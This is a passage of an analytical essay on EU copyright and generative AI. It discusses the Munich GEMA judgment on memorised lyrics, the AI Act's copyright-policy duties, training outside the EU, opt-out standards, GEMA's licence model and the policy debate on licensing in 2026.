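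There is also a practical reason not to demand a perfect result. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature, then tried to make them unlearn it. Unlearning substantially reduced the similarity between outputs and originals but left detectable traces of style. They also cite Jia and colleagues (2025), who found that standard tests overestimate how much a model has forgotten. The Dutch experiment is weaker evidence about infringement than about engineering, because copyright does not protect style as such and another language model did the scoring. Still, if developers cannot certify that a model has forgotten a text, reading Article 53 as a guarantee would put every large provider in breach.

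The judgment is probably best treated as evidence about the quality of a provider's copyright policy. One memorised lyric proves little, but a provider is in a much weaker position if it never tests for memorisation, or if it learns of a memorised song from a complaint and does nothing. Since the Munich judgment, such a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem. The Commission is not bound by the ruling, which comes from a regional court and is under appeal. But if the Court of Justice held that a memorised text is a reproduction, a policy that ignored memorisation would become very hard to defend.

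### One lyric, one compliant provider

Suppose a provider releases a new model in January 2027. It has signed the Code and published its training-data summary. Its crawlers respect opt-outs and paywalls, and a filter blocks known lyrics in its chatbot's answers. The model has nevertheless memorised the chorus of a song by a writer who never opted out.

Under the Munich reasoning, the provider infringes copyright even if it respects opt-outs, because the TDM exception covers the copy in the corpus but not the one in the parameters. The filter, if it works, prevents a second infringement in the output. A filter that searches for exact text could miss a slightly altered chorus, which may infringe if its original elements remain recognisable.

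The AI Act is easier to satisfy. The provider has a copyright policy, and the AI Office would presumably ask whether the policy was reasonable and whether the provider followed it. If the policy includes removing duplicate texts and testing the model for memorisation before release, the chorus that remains in the model looks like something those measures missed. If it includes neither, the Commission has an arguable case, although the provider could answer that the Code does not mention memorisation in the model either. The training-data summary raises no difficulty because it covers what went into training, not what the model retained.

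The provider has also kept its commitments under the Code. It took the lyric from an accessible site that had no rights reservation, and its filter is the kind of safeguard that the measure on outputs requires. The songwriter can write to the designated contact, but the complaints procedure is for breaches of the Code's commitments, and there has been none.

The songwriter would also have trouble finding out whether the song was used. The summary might list a large web dataset or a lyrics site, which would be a reason for suspicion, but this would show only that the provider took something from that source, not that it took the song. Lyrics pages contain very little text, so a small site could easily fall outside the top 10% of domains by volume, and popular lyrics appear on many sites that their authors do not control.

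GEMA had an easier start because the training data was undisputed and the chatbot printed the lyrics. In this example, the filter hides the outputs and the summary does not reveal that the song was in the training data. The songwriter would have to get around the filter or persuade a court to order disclosure before there is much proof of infringement. GEMA obtained such an order only after it had won. Recital 107 says the summary should help rightholders enforce their rights, but it is more likely to help a publisher with a large website, whose domain is likely to be listed, than someone who wrote one song.

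### When the training takes place outside the EU

Many of the largest models come from American companies, so it matters whether EU copyright standards apply to training in the United States. Recital 106 suggests that they do. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) paraphrases the recital as applying the policy duty wherever the copyright-relevant acts behind the training take place, as long as the provider places the model on the EU market. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that the purpose is to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer trains under weaker rules abroad and then competes in Europe with companies that followed stricter ones.

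Under copyright law, by contrast, each country's law governs copying on its own territory. *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (Poesen, 2025) starts from the position that, under the EU's Rome II Regulation, training falls under the law of the country where it happens. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) finds that this conflicts with the Act, which regulates models based on where providers offer them, while copyright law regulates acts based on where they take place. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, Quintais concludes that a provider which does all its copying and training outside the EU does not infringe the EU's text-and-data-mining rules by releasing the finished model in the EU.

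This leaves two ways to read Article 53, a distinction Quintais takes from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert. On the "minimalist" reading, the policy must ensure compliance with EU copyright law only where that law already applies. The AI Office could not then act against a company for ignoring European opt-outs while training in California. On the "maximalist" reading, the company must apply EU standards to its Californian training too. The minimalist reading respects the wording of the article, and a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks. But it deprives recital 106 of most of its purpose. It seems possible to give the recital some effect without extending copyright law abroad, by treating respect for opt-outs as a condition of selling in the EU. The Commission could then fine a provider for ignoring opt-outs in California, even though the rightholder could not sue for infringement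 of EU copyright law.

A French report would go further and change which copyright law applies. According to EAPIL's summary, *French Report on the Applicable Law to Generative AI Models* (2026), the report treats training and output as a single complex process and would apply the law of the place where the provider offers the model, citing recital 106 in support. This would close the gap, but it could subject one training run to the copyright law of every country where the chatbot is available.

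Only the hypothetical part of Advocate General Szpunar's opinion discusses whether EU law can protect rightholders against training outside the EU, and the CJEU press release reports no conclusion on the point. Szpunar does take the position that the press publishers' right can regulate chatbot answers built from fetched news articles without breaching the territorial principle.

The Suno court had to decide the point because Suno had trained its model in the United States. LG München I (2026) prohibited the company from copying six songs there to train a music generator. According to Conventus Law, the court applied American rather than EU copyright law under the Rome II Regulation, which fits Poesen's starting position and does not support the French proposal. The court based its jurisdiction on a German rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a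 single court.

Suno's defence under American law was fair use, a flexible exception that depends on four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. The Munich court found that none of the factors favoured Suno. It distinguished *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, two Californian decisions of 2025, because the training material in those cases had not reappeared in the models' outputs. Memorisation therefore counted against Suno under American law as well. An American court might weigh the factors differently, and the Munich court refused Suno's request for an expert on American law. Only collecting societies can use this route, at least one infringement must have taken place in Germany, and the court did not address whether American courts would enforce its order.

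German law applied to the finished model, which Suno's service stored on servers in Germany. If the parameters contain a copy of a song, storing them there makes a new reproduction in Germany, even if the original training was lawful. This copy falls outside Quintais's argument that releasing a foreign-trained model does not infringe the EU's mining rules, because that argument concerns the copying done for training.

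The Munich reasoning thus applies EU copyright law to foreign-trained models, but only for the works they have memorised. An author whose book was used in training but cannot be recovered from the model gains nothing from this reasoning and has to rely on how the Commission interprets recital 106. A provider would not necessarily avoid liability by moving its servers out of Europe. The Suno court treated offering German users a model with memorised songs as a separate infringement, complete as soon as users have access, even if nobody asks for the songs.

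## Licences or opt-outs: the judgment in the EU debate over copyright reform

The Munich court's reasoning makes the opt-out less decisive, since a songwriter can sue over a memorised song without having opted out, and a provider can lose even if it honoured every opt-out. Authors also have to opt out before training, when nobody can yet know which songs the model will memorise.

The opt-out is still the only recourse most authors have, since models memorise just a small part of their training data. The judgment therefore did not settle whether AI companies should pay for training in general, which is now the main question in the EU's copyright debate.

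### What GEMA wants to charge

In September 2024, less than two months before it sued OpenAI, GEMA presented a licence model at a Hamburg music festival, according to Music Business Worldwide's *GEMA proposes licensing model for AI-generated music*. GEMA's *Two components* sets out the terms. Under the first component, a provider pays 30% of all net income from its generative model or system, regardless of how it used the music in training. The second gives rightholders a share of what the generated music earns later, for example on other platforms or as background music.

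GEMA charges for training, which goes further than the Munich judgment. If a model retained nothing from GEMA's repertoire and never output any of it, the court's reasoning about memorisation would give GEMA no claim. GEMA's stronger basis for charging is its own opt-out. According to GEMA's *Text and data mining*, broadcasters and online services that license its works must also declare the opt-out in machine-readable form. If courts accept the opt-out, a developer needs permission to train on the songs whether or not the model memorises them. Licences and opt-outs are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, because a valid opt-out forces a developer to ask for a licence.

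The 30% rate suits a music generator like Suno much better than a general chatbot. If lyricists could claim 30% of ChatGPT's net income, novelists, news publishers and photographers could presumably claim the same, and the four claims would total 120% of that income. GEMA offers a separate licence, PLAI, for tools that analyse or transcribe music without generating any, reasoning that these tools do not compete with the works used to train them.

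In its annual report, GEMA also criticises the Commission's 2025 package for implementing the AI Act, saying that it fails to create transparency, leaves out many AI tools and gives AI companies neither an incentive nor an obligation to deal with creators. The criticism about transparency is fair for individual songs, since the training-data summary lists domains rather than works. The complaint about obligations applies to the Act itself, which requires providers to comply with copyright law but not to negotiate with anyone.

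Some AI companies pay for music, but the best-known deals are with record companies. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Der KI-Round-up*, reports that the major labels and their largest rivals now have licences with some AI firms. Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025, before the Munich judgment. Warner Music settled with Suno two weeks after the judgment, but that deal ended an American lawsuit. Neither deal is good evidence that the judgment made AI companies more willing to pay. As of December 2026, there is no clear sign that GEMA or any other collecting society has licensed a large AI company since the judgment.

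### Why others would keep the exception

The European Copyright Society worries that a rash decision by the Court of Justice could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service while creators still lack real consent and a fair share of the revenue. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) concerns Like Company v Google, not GEMA's case.

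Licensing presumably leads to concentration because Google can afford to license large catalogues and a European start-up or university usually can't. The separate worry about revenue is that licence money goes first to whoever holds the rights, often a label or publisher. A collecting society partly addresses this by paying authors as well as publishers, but someone still has to decide how much each song contributed to a model.

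The European Copyright Society takes no funding from interested parties, whereas Meta paid for the research behind *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank. Biga defends the opt-out as a compromise between unrestricted mining and a duty to license every item. Biga acknowledges that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for rightholders, and that an opt-out gives up some of the economic growth that unrestricted mining could bring. The brief adds that copyright still applies to what a model generates, so training is not the only stage at which authors can be protected. The Munich judgment supports that point but also makes it less helpful to Meta, because the judges found infringement in the model itself, before any output.

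Even supporters of the exception want clearer opt-outs. Keller blames AI companies for the confusion, arguing that their failure to agree on a standard leaves them exposed in court. *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for the Commission from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences, proposes a standard for opt-outs and an EU registry of them. It also proposes a levy to fund the open information ecosystem. Nobody would have to work out whose songs a model had used, but individual rightholders, including GEMA's members, would have no right to payment from the levy.

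### What counts as an opt-out?

For content publicly available online, an opt-out has to be machine-readable. The main German case on what this means is Kneschke v LAION. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training. The picture agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, but only in ordinary prose. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court suggested, without having to decide the point, that such wording could count as machine-readable because modern software can interpret it.

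The Hamburg Higher Regional Court took a stricter view when it dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, a month after the Munich judgment. It held that the terms had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. The same wording might count as machine-readable today, because software has improved since then.

In November, before the Hamburg ruling, Keller wrote that European courts were increasingly willing to read "machine-readable" flexibly. Keller thought the Munich judges would also have accepted more than formal standards like robots.txt if they had needed to decide the question. The Hamburg ruling casts doubt on that trend, at least for older datasets. This weakens GEMA's position if it ever challenges the copies in OpenAI's corpus, because OpenAI has raised the same objection to GEMA's notice.

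An agreed standard would spare courts much of this. Signatories of the Code of Practice already follow robots.txt, and must also follow other suitable protocols that stakeholders have "generally agreed" at EU level. The Commission has spent 2026 trying to list these protocols. Boniface de Champris (2026) reports in *Copyright & AI* that progress has been slow, with participants disagreeing at a first workshop in June and the Commission delaying the second. De Champris writes for a project of the technology industry association CCIA and complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, so this is an interested party's account.

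Much of the dispute is about whether an opt-out should attach to a website or to a work. Robots.txt attaches to a website, so only the site's owner can use it. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) offers an alternative that puts the reservation in a file's metadata, so that it travels with the work. De Champris objects that metadata can be altered, is routinely stripped from files, and can't reliably show who owns a work. De Champris also rejects TDMRep, a protocol developed by French publishers, and would leave standards to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The criticisms of metadata seem right, but robots.txt still can't help a songwriter whose lyrics are on other people's sites.

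A registry might let developers remove a registered song from their training data wherever it appears. The European Commission says in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it is finalising a study of a registry that would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work from its content. This would also help with memorisation, because a model can't memorise a song that has been completely removed from its training data. It would not protect a provider against claims from songwriters who never register.

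### Parliament's demands and the Commission's reply

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026, based on a report by the German conservative Axel Voss. The vote was 460 to 71 with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but the vote shows how much support there is for new rules.

In recital Y of *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament says it wants providers to supply an itemised list of each protected work they used for training. In the numbered paragraphs, it asks more vaguely for "source documentation". If a provider is not fully transparent, Parliament wants courts to presume that it used the protected works unless it proves otherwise (para. 24). Parliament also wants providers that lose in court to pay the rightholder's reasonable legal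 costs.

This presumption covers use, not infringement. It would greatly help an author who has validly opted out, because using the work for training would normally infringe. It would help other authors less, since under the Munich reasoning they would still have to show that the model memorised the work or reproduced it in an output. It would have added nothing in GEMA's case, where the use was undisputed.

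Parliament asks the Commission to examine whether providers could pay for past uses, and it supports voluntary collective licences for each sector. It opposes a global training licence for a flat-rate payment (para. 21), because it wants rightholders to negotiate the price and to be free to refuse. It also wants the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) to manage a list of opt-outs.

The resolution does not mention the Munich judgment, although Parliament voted four months after it. Recital T describes case law on AI training as "still scarce". The Commission's reply does not mention the judgment either, and cites only Like Company v Google. Members and officials must have known about the ruling and may have been influenced by it, but neither text documents that influence. Claims about the judgment's wider effects are predictions. Meese wrote that it "sends out a strong signal", and GEMA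 says it could have implications far beyond song lyrics.

The Commission replied cautiously. It answered the demand for itemised lists mainly by describing the existing summary template, and it did not commit to a presumption of use. It promised to explore new measures on licensing, enforcement and information for rightholders. It also expected the Court of Justice to interpret the TDM exception in Like Company v Google, but the Court may not do so if it follows the Advocate General on admissibility.

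As of early December 2026, the Commission is still reviewing the 2019 copyright directive and has not proposed a new law. It ran a consultation on AI and three other copyright topics from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The consultation's official title refers only to a "potential initiative", and Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the Commission is considering "targeted" changes.

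National governments are pushing for more. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) counted 11 on 17 November. By the culture ministers' meeting three days later there were 15, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, reports that GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, and GESAC, the European body for authors' societies, welcomed this as an important signal. News emerged on 3 December that 13 countries had asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for the use of creators' works to develop AI (Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026)). Germany led this call too, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026).

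*Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) describes the unusual payment scheme that Germany proposed in its submission to the consultation. Providers would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human works, and collecting societies would distribute the money. Only rightholders who let developers train on their works for free would receive a share. Those who opt out could negotiate their own licences instead. The German government also warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or less available.

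The judgment is most likely to have influenced policy in Germany, since the case involved a German court and German songs. But the proposal ties payment to competition from AI outputs instead of building on the court's reasoning, so it would cover authors whose works a model was trained on but did not memorise. Deciding which outputs compete with human works may be hard, and dividing the money may be harder.

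### Can rightholders bargain?

Parliament wants a licensing market that "restores the bargaining power of rights holders", which implies that they have lost it. Advocate General Szpunar is more optimistic about news publishers. In point 235 of his opinion, he writes that his reading of the law "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because they can block scraping and chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news.

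EU copyright exceptions must pass a three-step test: they may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and may not unreasonably harm rightholders. Szpunar concludes that the test does not require a narrower reading of the TDM exception. It is harder to argue that the opt-out protects rightholders from unreasonable harm if they can't withhold their works in practice.

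The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel thinks Szpunar assumed this bargaining power without evidence. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) found that 34 of the opinion's 239 points make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. The European Commission and competition authorities in France, Germany, Spain and the UK have examined negotiations between news publishers and Google since 2020, but the opinion cites none of them. He accepts that a claim can be correct without a source, and that several of the unsourced ones are standard.

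Schrepel's main objection is about what happens if negotiations fail. In point 227 of the opinion, Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become less visible in search results. The publisher risks losing most of its readers, while Google loses one source among many. This objection to point 235 is persuasive as it applies to Google, but weaker for an AI company that does not also control a dominant search engine, because blocking that company's bots does a publisher much less harm.

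A single lyricist has almost no leverage, since a model can be trained without one song and developers can probably get the lyrics from other people's websites anyway. GEMA can withhold its whole repertoire, which would matter far more for a music generator than for a chatbot. But it can do so only if its opt-out is valid and developers can recognise its songs online, and neither point is settled.

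The Munich judgment adds the threat of a lawsuit, although this mostly helps the writers of hits, because those are the songs models memorise. It also gives providers a cheaper alternative to GEMA's licence, which is to remove GEMA's songs from their training data or prevent their models from memorising them. A music generator with a net income of €50 million, for example, would owe €15 million a year under the first component of the licence. It would pay only if the repertoire was worth more to it than the difference between that fee and the cost of the alternative. So memorisation claims alone seem unlikely to support a fee of 30%.

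There is little public evidence of what a fair fee would be. GEMA's 30% is an asking price it set before any court had ruled. Warner and Universal are large rightholders that reached licensing deals when they had lawsuits to settle, so their deals are weak evidence of what a songwriter or small publisher could get.

Germany's proposal would give rightholders a fallback in licence negotiations. At present, an author who does not opt out generally receives nothing for training, and one who opts out receives nothing unless a developer agrees to a licence. Under the German plan, an author who could not get a good offer could allow training and collect a share through a collecting society. A developer would then have to offer more than that share to make a separate licence attractive. How much this helps depends on the rate, and a very low one would leave authors with roughly the bargaining position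 they have now.
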